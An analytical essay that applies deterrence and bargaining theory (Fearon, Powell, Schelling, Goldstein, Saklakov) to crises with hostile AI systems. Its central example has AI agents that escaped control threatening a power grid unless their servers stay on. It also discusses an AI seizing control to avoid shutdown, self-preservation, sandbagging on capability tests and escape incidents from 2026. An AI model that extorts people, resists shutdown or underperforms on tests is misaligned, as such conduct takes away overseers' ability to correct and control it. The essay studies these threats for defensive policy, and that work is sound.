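# Deterrence and bargaining between states and hostile AI systems in a crisis

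## What is a crisis with a hostile AI system, and who are the parties?

A hostile AI system is an AI system, or a group of copies of one, that no human controls and that acts against the interests of a state. "Hostile" refers only to the system's conduct, and the system need not have feelings or be conscious. Such a system would usually be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A crisis begins when a government must choose, with little time and poor information, whether to attack the system, threaten it, bargain with it or wait.

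The theory of deterrence and bargaining, which economists and political scientists developed mainly for disputes between states, is relevant to that choice, as is research on how AI systems behave when control over them fails. No public record shows a state negotiating with a hostile AI system, so the closest thing to practical experience is a small number of exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, which the research organisation RAND ran four times with players acting as a committee of the US National Security Council.

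*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the AI threats to national security into rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, so both parties are governments. When people use AI as a weapon, those people are still the opponent, and a state can threaten, arrest or bargain with them in familiar ways. When an AI system is outside human control, there is no government or human culprit to deal with. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States call this a blind spot, because defence planners have prepared for human opponents, whether states or not, and have no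 doctrine for a powerful AI system that directs itself.

### The grid case and the language of coercion

In an invented example, the grid case, a group of AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks on their own) is running outside human control on rented servers. The agents have gained access to the control systems of a regional power grid. They tell the grid operator that they will cut the power unless their servers stay on. The government can locate some of the servers and order their owners to switch them off, but it does not know whether it has found them all.

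Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect that acting will leave it worse off. Compellence means using threats to make an opponent stop or undo something it has already begun. The government in the grid case needs to deter the agents from cutting the power and compel them to give up the access they already hold.

A state can deter hostile AI agents by threatening punishment or by denial. To threaten punishment, it can warn the agents that if they cut the power, it will shut down every server it can find. Denial means making the act unlikely to succeed. For example, if engineers put the circuit breakers under manual control, the agents' commands have no effect, and agents that expect this have less reason to send them.

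A threat must also come with assurance, the promise that the opponent will be spared if it complies. Suppose the agents expect the government to switch off their servers as soon as the grid is safe. If they gave up the grid, they would lose their only protection and gain nothing, and a more frightening threat would not change that. The agents must also reassure the government, which will leave the servers running only if it expects the power to stay on.

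Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, takes these requirements from Thomas Schelling, the economist whose 1960s books shaped the field. The threatening side must communicate its threat clearly. The threat must endanger something the opponent values, so the threatening side has to know what that is. The opponent must believe the threat and also believe that complying will spare it. Lonergan writes about AI as a tool that states use, so applying her list to an AI opponent is an analogy, and whether each requirement can be met with such an opponent is an open question.

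Someone who refuses an offer ("do this, and I will give you something you lack") stays where they were, while someone who refuses a threat ("comply, or I harm you") ends up worse off than if the other side had never appeared. A government may therefore welcome offers from a party but prefer to have no way of receiving its threats. The same sentence can be an offer or a threat, depending on who says it. "Pay us and the grid will stay stable" is an offer when it comes from a maintenance company and a threat when it comes from agents that have broken in, because the grid would have been stable without them.

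The distinction depends on a baseline of what would otherwise have happened, which the two sides may dispute. To the government, leaving the servers on is a concession, because it would normally shut down computers that unauthorised agents are using. The agents could describe the shutdown as the original threat and their hold on the grid as a response to it. The choice of description affects which bargains look like extortion, and so which ones a government can defend in public, but it doesn't change what either side can do.

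The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. In the grid case, the government gets a blackout of uncertain length, and the agents lose the servers that the government has located. The disagreement point often differs from the situation when talks begin, which in this case is that the power is on and the servers are running. A threat lowers the other side's disagreement point, while an offer does not change it. Either side can also raise its own disagreement point without communicating with the other. If engineers learn to restore power by hand within an hour, the government has much less to lose if talks fail, and the agents' message gives them much less leverage.

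### When is an AI system a party to a bargain?

Deterrence and bargaining assume an opponent that can respond to threats and offers. A failing dam can endanger a region, but threats and offers have no effect on it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein names three features that make an AI system the kind of opponent that can respond: it has goals that conflict with those of humans, it can reason strategically, and it has power on roughly a human scale.

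He points out that AI companies set out to build systems that pursue goals, but that a system acquires its goals in training rather than having developers write them in. The rewards used in training may not match what the developer intended, and a goal that looked right in training can lead to different behaviour in new surroundings. He adds the argument, known as instrumental convergence, that more power, resources and autonomy will usually help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is, and that humans want to hold these things too.

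Strategic reasoning is the ability to anticipate what others will decide and plan accordingly. Goldstein divides it into planning, modelling the beliefs and goals of others, understanding one's own situation, and deception. He thinks existing systems already have many of these skills. He uses "human-level power" to mean roughly the range of abilities that people have, which is enough for cyberattacks, drone attacks, or chemical and biological terrorism.

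He excludes AI systems much weaker than humans because they would pose little risk, and vastly stronger ones because they would have no reason to bargain. A settlement is attractive only to a side that would lose something by fighting, and a vastly stronger system would lose almost nothing, just as people lose almost nothing when they step on an ant-hill. His analysis therefore covers a wide middle range of capability and does not apply to an AI system that could defeat humanity with negligible losses.

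The lower limit suits his subject, war, meaning large-scale, violent and sustained conflict. It is too strict for a hostage crisis, because a kidnapper is far weaker than the state he bargains with. The grid case depends on leverage, which is what one side can withhold from the other or inflict on it. Access to a single control system may give considerable leverage to agents that would lose any wider contest.

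Generous and colleagues doubt that such an opponent could be a party. They argue that deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and they think a highly capable, self-preserving AI system outside human control is unlikely to work that way. They report no test of this judgement. It is also hard to reconcile with their description of the system as self-preserving, because such a system has something to lose. Their stronger point is that once a system can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, legal liability and even military force may not affect anything it depends on. The state could then lack leverage however well the system reasoned.

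Economists commonly treat a preference as a pattern in choices, so we can say that an AI system prefers one outcome to another without taking a view about its mind. If agents that cannot keep both their servers and their grid access repeatedly give up the grid access, they prefer the servers in this sense. For deterrence, it is useful to know whether agents act differently when the consequences of their actions change, and an observer can check that from outside.

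In *Deviant Machines*, the criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) take this approach. They study the AI incidents of 2026 without attributing intent to the systems involved, and they rate separately how certain it is that an agent acted and how certain it is why. For the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they rate the first as high and the second as medium. They treat a model's written reasoning as an account of its conduct that may be unfaithful, not as a report of its motive. A government in a crisis would have to do the same with much less material, perhaps a few messages and a few days of network records, so its estimate of what the system values would be rough.

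### Four situations that call for different answers

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This scope is sensible for emergency planning but too broad for deciding whether to negotiate, because it includes cases where there is no party to negotiate with and nothing to negotiate over.

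The system may still be inside its developer's computers. The developer owns the machines and can disconnect them from the network and stop the program, so the work is mostly security and shutdown, and the government's role is to make sure that it happens. In October 2026 three US agencies issued guidance for this situation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. Actions induced by an outside attacker do not count. The agencies single out two ways an agent might persist: copying the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and running the model unmonitored. Either could leave a working copy beyond the developer's reach.

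Agents may instead be loose on the internet and make no demands, which leaves a government with nothing to accept or refuse. It can search for the agents, get their accounts and servers shut down, and secure the systems they are likely to attack. It could also publish a threat or an offer, but might never learn whether the agents had noticed it. The incidents of 2026, in which agents under training or evaluation reached outside systems, fall between this situation and the previous one. None of the cases that Lemieux and Abouzeid list includes a demand to a government.

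The grid case is a different kind of situation, in which a system holds something hostage and makes demands. A government that refuses may bring on the blackout, while one that agrees may keep the power on but teach these agents, or others, that taking a grid works. Governments know this dilemma from kidnapping and hijacking, so experience with human hostage-takers is most relevant here, although agents differ from kidnappers in ways that may limit the comparison.

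A population of AI systems with its own resources would be a different kind of party. Goldstein suggests that one could form gradually, as AI systems begin with small joint actions, such as strikes at the companies that use them, and go on to pool money through digital currencies, settle common policy by online polling, and set up mutual protection schemes that they eventually finance by taxing one another. Such a population might also form through very large corporations run by AI systems. He argues that it would not need to be a state to fight a war, since most wars today are civil wars and loosely organised groups can fight them. This is speculation, but a government facing such a population would have to decide what lasting terms it could accept, rather than whether to pay a ransom. The population would also have more to lose and more to trade because it owned resources.

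A single crisis can pass through several of these situations. The agents in the grid case would have been on a developer's computers before escaping, and it would have been easiest to stop them before they had the means to threaten anyone.

### An opponent that may be many and may be silent

Bargaining theory usually starts with two identifiable players, but a hostile AI system may consist of thousands of copies, and it is unclear whether they make up one player or many. Goldstein holds that his analysis covers a single agent, a swarm of identical agents and a government of different agents, because the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players. That may be right about the general causes of war, but a particular deal depends heavily on whether the copy that sends the messages can commit the others to it.

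The Hugging Face break-in gives some reason for doubt. According to War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, some agents took steps they expected to end their own run because the information would help the other agents, while others refused to take part in the attack. The essay warns against reading loyalty or fear of death into this, and the agents were in a scored test, not a confrontation with a state. Still, such behaviour would weaken a threat to delete one copy, and disagreement among copies would make a promise from any one of them less reliable.

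The opponent may also lack the things that states usually threaten. Goldstein observes that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. The computers they run on may be in human cities, so attacking them would endanger people nearby.

The system may also never communicate with the government. Lonergan stresses that whether a threat deters depends on how the adversary perceives it. With human adversaries, a government learns this from replies, intermediaries and long acquaintance. If the agents in the grid case had sent no message, the government could not have known whether they had understood its warning, or whether a quiet week meant compliance or preparation. Manual control of the breakers would still protect the grid because, unlike threats of punishment and promises of restraint, it does not depend on a message getting through.

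## When would both sides prefer a settlement to a fight?

Fighting destroys things that both sides want. If two opponents could foresee how a war would end, they would do better to agree on that result and avoid the damage, yet wars happen. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that the usual explanations show why a leader might expect to gain from a war, but not what stopped the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred. Political scientists call his answer the bargaining model of war. It is a theory about states, which Goldstein applies to AI systems.

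### The bargaining range

Suppose a government and a hostile AI system dispute a stock of resources, such as computing power or control of a network, with a total value of 1. A fight destroys a share d of the stock, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI system wins with probability p, it gets p(1 − d) on average from fighting, and the government gets (1 − p)(1 − d).

A settlement would give the AI system a share x and leave the humans 1 − x. The AI system prefers this to fighting if x is greater than p(1 − d). The humans prefer it if 1 − x is greater than (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the same as saying that x is less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides therefore prefer a settlement whenever

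p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

These are the two ends of the bargaining range. Its width is the upper end minus the lower, which equals d, the share that fighting would destroy. A change in p moves the range up or down but does not close it. Even a side that would probably lose can get something from a settlement, because the stronger side also avoids losses by not fighting.

If an AI system has a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of the stock, fighting is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the AI system and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the humans. The humans will accept any settlement that leaves them more than 0.56, so both sides prefer a settlement that gives the AI system between 0.24 and 0.44. Goldstein's preprint gives the upper end of this range as (1 − p)(1 − d), which would be 0.56, but that is the share the humans need to keep. If the AI system received 0.5, the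 humans would be left with 0.5 and would rather fight.

The range also shows when one side has a reason to upset the existing arrangement. If the AI system in this example holds 0.1 at the start, it would gain by fighting unless the humans conceded at least another 0.14. If it holds 0.3, both sides would lose by fighting, so neither can credibly threaten to attack.

In Fearon's example, two players divide $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average after subtracting the $20, and both players do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon lets the cost of fighting differ between the sides and measures it against what each side could win, so the same damage counts for less when the stakes are higher. AI agents that expect to lose everything if the government switches them off may treat heavy damage as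 a small cost, which narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

The result assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Fearon defends this assumption for state leaders on the grounds that they normally want to keep their territory and power, and would eventually lose both if they gambled repeatedly. The assumption may not hold for an AI system that acquired its goals in training. A system that treats anything short of complete success as failure will prefer an even chance of everything to a guaranteed half, so there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

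The stake must also be divisible, and some stakes seem indivisible. For example, agents either have access to a power grid or they don't. Fearon argues that opponents can usually get around this by adding money or other issues to the deal, taking turns, or drawing lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. The government could insist on getting the whole grid back and still bargain over how many servers stay on and for how long. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are commitment problems, in which a settlement fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) illustrate his point in *Causes of War* with two sides who could toss a coin for a prize they cannot split, but nothing may bind the loser to hand it over.

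Two sides may go to war even when there are settlements both would prefer to fighting. If one side can make a final demand and knows exactly how much the other would concede before fighting, it will demand that much and get it. If it has to guess, a larger demand gains more if the other side gives in but is more likely to start a war. Fearon shows that under broad conditions the best demand carries some risk of war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that conditions like Fearon's are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. A government could use the model to work out which terms are worth offering, but not to forecast how a given crisis will end.

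### How disagreement about the odds closes the range

So far both sides have used the same p. Now let a be the AI system's estimate of its own chance of winning, and let h be the humans' estimate of that same chance. The AI system will accept no less than a(1 − d), and the humans will concede no more than 1 − (1 − h)(1 − d), which equals d + h(1 − d). A settlement exists only if the AI system's minimum is no greater than the humans' maximum. Dividing both by 1 − d gives the condition

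a − h ≤ d/(1 − d).

If fighting would destroy a fifth of the stock, a settlement is possible only when the AI system's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate of that chance by no more than 0.25. Suppose the AI system puts its chance at 0.6 and the humans put it at 0.3. The AI system then wants at least 0.48 of the stock, but the humans will concede at most 0.44, so they can't agree. If the AI system lowered its estimate to 0.5, it would accept 0.40, and any share between 0.40 and 0.44 would be acceptable to both sides.

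The limit rises with the share of the stock that a fight would destroy. If the fight would destroy half, the limit is 1, and no disagreement can close the range. If it would destroy 5 per cent, a gap of little more than five percentage points is enough to close it. Disagreement about who would win therefore prevents a settlement more easily when a fight would destroy little. In the grid case, the government may think that it can win with little destruction by switching off servers, while the agents may think that they can do so by moving to new ones.

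Fearon asks why rational opponents would hold different estimates for long, since both would gain by pooling what they know and finding the deal. He answers that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A weak side gains by looking strong, and a strong side may gain by hiding a weapon or a plan, since an opponent who learns of it can prepare.

Before the war between Japan and Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. In the model, a gap of nearly 0.5 between the two sides' estimates rules out a settlement unless the war would destroy about a third of what is at stake. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved, but they could not correct the Russians simply by telling them, because the Russians had no reason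 to believe them.

The agents in the grid case would have the same difficulty. If they claimed to control forty substations, the government would learn nothing, because agents that controlled only two would lose nothing by making the same claim and so would make it too. A signal is informative only if a weaker sender would find it too costly. The agents could cut the power to one district for ten minutes, but that would show the engineers which access to close, and it could provoke the attack they wanted to avoid. Fearon notes that costly signals can raise the risk of war for this kind of reason.

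Better diplomacy cannot fully solve the problem. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish private information about a side's willingness to fight from private information about its strength. If both sides know the true odds, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to them (0.3 for the AI system in the example above), and both will accept. When strength is private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will fight unless it gets a larger share. But if claiming to be strong brought a larger share at no risk, weak sides would make the same claim. The procedure therefore has to attach some risk of war to the claim. A government probably cannot observe a hostile AI system's strength.

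### Are humans and AI systems likelier to disagree?

Goldstein, whose article appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in July 2025, thinks that they are. Many of his reasons concern how hard it is to estimate the odds at all. Developers measure AI systems with benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks, and he observes that nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking a scored test of practical skill, which measures something an AI system would use in a conflict. Such a test still doesn't give the odds of a conflict, which also depend on how the defenders respond and how many copies are running. In the grid case, the government couldn't learn from any benchmark how many servers it has missed.

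He also points out that humans and AI systems have never fought a war, whereas human enemies have often fought each other before. The incidents of 2026 start a record, but none was a contest with a state over demands, so this reason mostly still holds. His point that the fighting itself would be unfamiliar mostly holds too. Its outcome might depend on access to data rather than on territory, biological weapons would not affect software, and AI systems may decide far faster than people can.

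Goldstein's next reason is that developers have little insight into how a trained system will pursue its goals, and it may surprise them outside their tests. Investigators of the 2026 incidents had more evidence than his argument allows for, because they could read the agents' written reasoning, though it may not have reflected how the agents actually made their decisions. The incidents do support his claim that systems can surprise their developers.

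Goldstein recognises that difficulty in estimating the odds does not by itself close the bargaining range, because two sides that are equally unsure may reach similar estimates. The estimates must also diverge, and he suggests that they could because humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, both may bluff, and humans will be overconfident. Bluffs are harder to detect when nobody has a good baseline. An AI system that expected a later conflict would also have a reason to do badly on tests of dangerous skills, which could make those tests unreliable measures of its strength.

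Goldstein expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be docile tools, and so to put the human chance of victory at 1. He doubts that the bargaining model can apply to people who think this way, but it can if they take into account the damage they would suffer even in victory. With h = 0 and d = 0.2, humans who are certain of victory would still concede up to 0.2 to avoid that damage, and a settlement exists as long as the AI system puts its own chance of victory at 0.25 or less. The greater danger is that officials will see only a technical fault to repair and never consider an offer. The American guidance of October 2026 shows that governments now plan for agents that escape control, which is evidence against complacency, but planning to contain an agent is different from considering what settlement it would accept.

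His remedies are better tests of the capabilities that matter in a conflict, research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI systems that weigh evidence as people do. The first two would mainly improve the humans' estimate. The condition depends on the gap between the two sides' estimates, so a government would also have to correct an AI system that overrates its own chances, but the government has reasons to keep its defences secret.

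### Keeping a fight limited

Even after a fight begins, the two sides can prefer a limited one to a total one. Goldstein uses these illustrative payoffs, with the humans' payoff first:

| | AI system fights a total war | AI system fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Humans fight a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. If a side thinks the other will hold back with probability π, holding back is worth 0.4π to it and total war is worth 0.3π + 0.1(1 − π). The two are equal at π = 0.5, so with these payoffs, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

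Enemies seldom negotiate such limits during a war. Schelling argued that they rely instead on focal points, which are solutions that stand out to both sides. People who must all name the same positive number without talking to each other tend to choose 1. In war, a shoreline, a river, or the line between nuclear and other weapons can serve as a focal point. In the 1950s, for example, China and the United States kept their fighting to Korea. A limit of "slightly fewer bombs" would fail because neither side could tell when the other had crossed it.

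Many of these limits rest on symmetry. In 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed aiming at an enemy's forces and not its cities, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. That works against an enemy with cities of its own, but Goldstein argues that an AI system may have nothing equivalent. If any copy of a general-purpose system can join the fight, none of them is clearly a civilian. Familiar categories of weapon may have little relevance to software. Distance weakens armies and so helps to keep far-off states at peace, but it may not separate humans from AI systems. Tit for tat becomes hard to apply when neither side can tell which of its own acts would match what the other has just done.

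I would not follow that argument all the way to his suggestion that such a conflict may slide inescapably into total war.

Schelling called symmetry an important feature of a limit, but he did not call it a requirement. Two sides can exchange different kinds of things if each has something to lose and both can see where the limit is. The agents in the grid case could leave the hospitals' power supply alone while the government leaves one group of servers running. Systems that learned from human writing may recognise the places that people treat as special, but they would still need a reason to spare them. The two sides would also have no obvious way to weigh a hospital against a server.

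Goldstein borrows one solution from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists". A government would announce in advance what the AI system would lose for each hostile act, for example by matching each city to a particular cluster of computers. This would give the two sides the way to compare their losses that they otherwise lack. But the threatened loss has to matter to the system, and a system with copies elsewhere may lose little when one cluster stops running. The humans might lose more if their banks and hospitals use the same computers.

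He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that any conflict would centre on a visible border. A border limits a fight only if most of what the AI system values lies behind it, and the system can keep copies of itself outside. The territory would also give the system a base from which to grow stronger. His other proposals include clearly separating civilian from military AI systems, giving AI systems physical bodies, and granting them property and contract rights so that they have more to lose. Most of these measures would have to be in place long before a crisis, so a government that faced the grid case tomorrow could use only the price list.

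### Trust or preempt

In a crisis, each side may attack because it expects the other to attack first. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models this choice for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broadly human abilities. The system earns a reward r in each period it runs. It values each later period at a fraction γ of the one before, so a γ close to 1 means it is patient. In each period, the humans shut it down with probability s.

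Cooperating is then worth r/(1 − γ(1 − s)) to the system. Seizing control brings a one-time loss of C but permanently removes the risk of shutdown, so it is worth −C + γr/(1 − γ). Saklakov calls the value of seizing control minus the value of cooperating the confrontation incentive, Δ. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per period, Δ is positive if C is less than about 49 periods of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, Δ is positive only if C is less than about 3.7 periods of reward. A very impatient system, with γ = 0.5, would not fight even at a 50 per cent risk.

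Saklakov then lets the humans respond. They can trust the system or preempt it by trying to shut it down, and the system can cooperate or fight. He states most of the payoffs in words:

| | AI system cooperates | AI system fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | Humans: high. AI system: high | Humans: very low. AI system: the value of seizing control |
| Humans preempt | Humans: moderate. AI system: zero | Humans: low. AI system: low |

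An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. Saklakov concludes that conflict is the only equilibrium if Δ is zero or more, because the system then loses nothing by fighting humans who trust it. The humans foresee this and preempt, and the system fights because it expects an attack. If Δ is negative, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium.

The table does not fully support the conclusion. The conclusion holds only if the system does at least as well by resisting a shutdown as by accepting one, but the payoff marked "low" may be less than zero. In that case, a system facing preemption would rather give in, and neither conflict nor peace is a stable pair of choices. Saklakov also assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds, and he gives the two sides no way to make an offer. The bargaining model, by contrast, starts from a risky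 fight and lets the sides share what they save by avoiding it.

The humans could still offer to lower s, the risk of shutdown, because they control it. If that risk were zero, Δ would equal −C − r, which is negative whatever the cost of fighting. A smaller reduction can also be enough. If the patient system with γ = 0.99 would lose 20 periods of reward by seizing control, it fights at a shutdown risk of 1 per cent per period but cooperates at a quarter of 1 per cent. The agents in the grid case are asking for this kind of concession when they demand that their servers stay on. The concession would help only if the agents believed the promise, and it would leave the humans less able to act if the agents became more dangerous.

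Saklakov assumes that both sides know each other's incentives. Baliga and Sjöström show that the outcome can be much worse when they don't. Suppose that striking first brings an advantage and that a few opponents would attack no matter what. Some players who would prefer peace attack because they might be facing one of these few. Their attacks give more cautious players a reason to attack too, and so on. Under some conditions everyone attacks, even if the chance of meeting a true aggressor is close to zero. This is called the Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes.

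A smaller first-strike advantage weakens the trap. If people controlled the circuit breakers by hand, the agents would gain less by cutting the power before the government acts. The government's first-strike advantage is harder to give up. If a shutdown works only when it surprises the agents before they can copy themselves elsewhere, officials have a strong reason to act early, and agents that understand this have a reason to act first.

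### Dispute or natural catastrophe?

Critics of this approach say that a disaster caused by AI would be less like a quarrel between states than like a hurricane or an asteroid, which can't be negotiated with. They also compare humans facing such an AI to ants, which would gain little by working out what they could offer people.

The comparison with ants is about a difference in power, which the bargaining model can represent. If the AI system has a 99 per cent chance of winning a fight that would destroy 1 per cent of the stock, the bargaining range gives it between about 98 and 99 per cent, leaving humans with 1 to 2 per cent. Both sides would still prefer a settlement in this range to fighting, but people might not be able to live on their share. Goldstein responds by leaving systems this strong out of his analysis.

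The comparison with a hurricane fits any system that does not respond to threats or offers, and a government facing one should spend its effort on containment and repair. The agents in the grid case say their conduct depends on what happens to their servers, and the government can test that claim. Goldstein's reply therefore applies only to hostile AI systems that respond to threats or offers, and the critics are right about the rest. It also applies to a system only while its power stays within the middle range, which may not be long if the system is growing quickly.

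## Would a settlement last as the AI grows stronger, and on what terms?

A government and a hostile AI system may agree exactly about who would win a fight and how much it would destroy, and still fail to settle because the AI system is growing stronger. Terms that match today's balance of strength will become outdated, and no court or police force can make the stronger side keep its word. Fearon stresses that this commitment problem doesn't depend on hidden information or ill will. The side that is losing ground has no reason to rely on a promise that the other will later gain by breaking, even if both want to avoid a war.

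### A two-round example

In an illustration with invented numbers, humans and an AI system divide one unit of resources in each of two rounds. A war in round one destroys a fifth of each round's unit, and the winner keeps the rest. The AI system starts with a 10 per cent chance of winning, so humans who fight at once get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per round on average, or 1.44 in total.

If the humans settle instead, the AI system can give them at most the whole unit in round one. By round two, its chance of winning has risen to 90 per cent. Humans could then get only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 by fighting, so the AI system concedes only that much. Settling therefore gives the humans at most 1.08 in total, which is less than they would get by fighting in round one.

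Peace would leave the two sides 2 units to share, while war would leave them 1.6. If the AI system could bind itself to leave the humans half of round two, the humans would get 1.5 in total and the AI system would get 0.5, more than the 0.16 it can expect from a war in round one. But in round two, it could keep 0.92 by breaking the promise.

A smaller shift in power does not cause this problem. If the AI system's chance of winning rises only to 30 per cent, humans could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting in round two, so settling can give them up to 1.56. With these numbers, a settlement is possible if the AI system's chance of winning in round two is at most 45 per cent.

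Fearon notes that the declining side also has a commitment problem. Humans would get better terms in round two if they could commit to fighting unless they received more than 0.08. The AI system could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from that fight, so it would never concede more than 0.28. Even then, the humans' total would be 1.28, less than the 1.44 they would get from war in round one. With a shift in power this large, fighting in round one is better for them no matter who sets the later terms.

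*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general version of this test. War follows when the shift in power between one round and the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If the rounds go on without end, both sides are patient and the shift is permanent, war is certain once the rise in one side's chance of winning exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share that war destroys. With d = 0.2, the limit is 25 percentage points. The same limit applies when the two sides disagree about the odds. The limit is lower than with two rounds because one generous round cannot make up for many bad ones. It assumes that the declining side keeps everything that peace saves. If the rising side takes some of it, a smaller shift is enough to cause war.

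In the example, the humans expect no war in round two, but they fight because they would otherwise have to accept 0.08 peacefully in that round. Fearon stresses this because people often assume that a declining state strikes for fear of a later attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it could have used its control of oil to demand a great deal. By the same reasoning, a government could attack an AI system even if it never expects the system to attack anyone.

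### Why declining states often wait

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop an adverse shift in power. Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up its logic as "better now than later" and distinguishes it from preemption, in which a state expects an imminent attack and tries to strike first. He expects the temptation to grow with the size of the shift, its speed, and the belief that it is permanent. The temptation is also stronger when the rising side is about to cross a threshold. For example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian nuclear facility in 2007.

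Many states have let a rival overtake them or cross a threshold such as getting nuclear weapons. Britain did not fight the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. Levy says he can think of no war in which the preventive motive was enough by itself. This evidence is all about states, so it applies to AI systems only by analogy, but it is a reason not to treat the two-round example as a forecast.

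Declining states often have alternatives to war, such as finding allies, building up their own forces or strengthening their economies. Some expect the shift in power to be temporary, as Britain did with Germany in the mid-1930s. A rapid shift leaves less time for these alternatives. Goldstein expects AI systems to grow quickly and unevenly. Their abilities improve with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and a system that helps to improve itself could grow faster and faster.

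Levy also points out that a strike has little value if the target can soon rebuild. A state may need years to replace a reactor, but an AI system may need only one surviving copy and new computers. Suppose that the AI system in the example loses the war in round one but returns in round two with a 90 per cent chance of winning. The humans would get 0.72 in round one and at most 0.08 in round two. Their total would be at most 0.80, which is less than the 1.08 they could get by settling. A government that isn't confident of finding every copy therefore has a much weaker case for a preventive attack, even if the system is growing quickly.

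Power can also shift toward the government. In the grid case, the agents' leverage may be shrinking as engineers put more circuit breakers under manual control and investigators find more servers. As the declining side, the agents then have a reason to act soon, because a threat to cut the power is worth more today than it will be next week. If they can see the work to protect the grid progressing, it could prompt the blackout it is meant to prevent, so the government has a reason to do that work quickly and secretly.

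Powell shows that an advantage to striking first works in a similar way. A side that decides to talk gives up its chance of surprise and lets its opponent strike first, which amounts to a shift in power. If a war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, no division of them can prevent an attack when a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if its opponent does. Suppose a government would defeat the agents 80 per cent of the time if it struck first, but only 50 per cent of the time if they did. The gap is 30 points, so any division would give at least one side a reason to attack.

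Better information helps when the two sides disagree about the odds, but it does not solve a commitment problem and may bring war closer. Powell gives the example of Britain before the Second World War, whose leaders were at first unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. As they became more certain of his aims, they became more convinced that they could not satisfy him. Similarly, a test that revealed how fast an AI system was growing stronger might persuade a government that it had to act at once.

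Powell also describes a reason to fight that requires no shift in power. A side may have to spend so much on guarding against its opponent that it would rather try to remove the threat. Suppose a settlement gives humans 0.9 of each unit, but they must spend 0.3 on defences they can never relax. That leaves them with 0.6, less than the 0.72 they would get by fighting. A government that had to keep every power station, bank and hospital permanently ready for an AI attack might reason this way.

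### Bargains over off-switches and self-improvement

Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Fearon attributes Finland's refusal partly to its belief that Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Both countries suffered heavy losses in the war that followed. On this account, the obstacle to a settlement was that Stalin could not commit himself to stop there, though the islands may have looked indivisible.

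An off-switch has the same property, because a government that gives up its ability to shut a system down loses the means of enforcing whatever the system promised in return. In the grid case, the agents could use the servers to copy themselves, earn money or train a more capable version of themselves, so a concession that looks modest today may change who would win next month.

Some concessions are more dangerous than others. Powell reviews a model by Fearon in which each piece of territory makes its owner a little stronger. As long as small transfers cause only small changes in power, the two sides never fight. The rising side keeps asking for the most the other will concede without fighting, and the other keeps agreeing. War becomes possible when a single transfer causes a jump in power. Powell finds that if war destroys a share d of the stakes, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to ensure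 a fight, which is again 25 points when d is 0.2.

A government can hand over computing time in small amounts, but giving up the last working off-switch could cause a jump of this size. A government that makes only small concessions could avoid war at every step and still end up with very little, because each concession weakens its position when the next demand comes.

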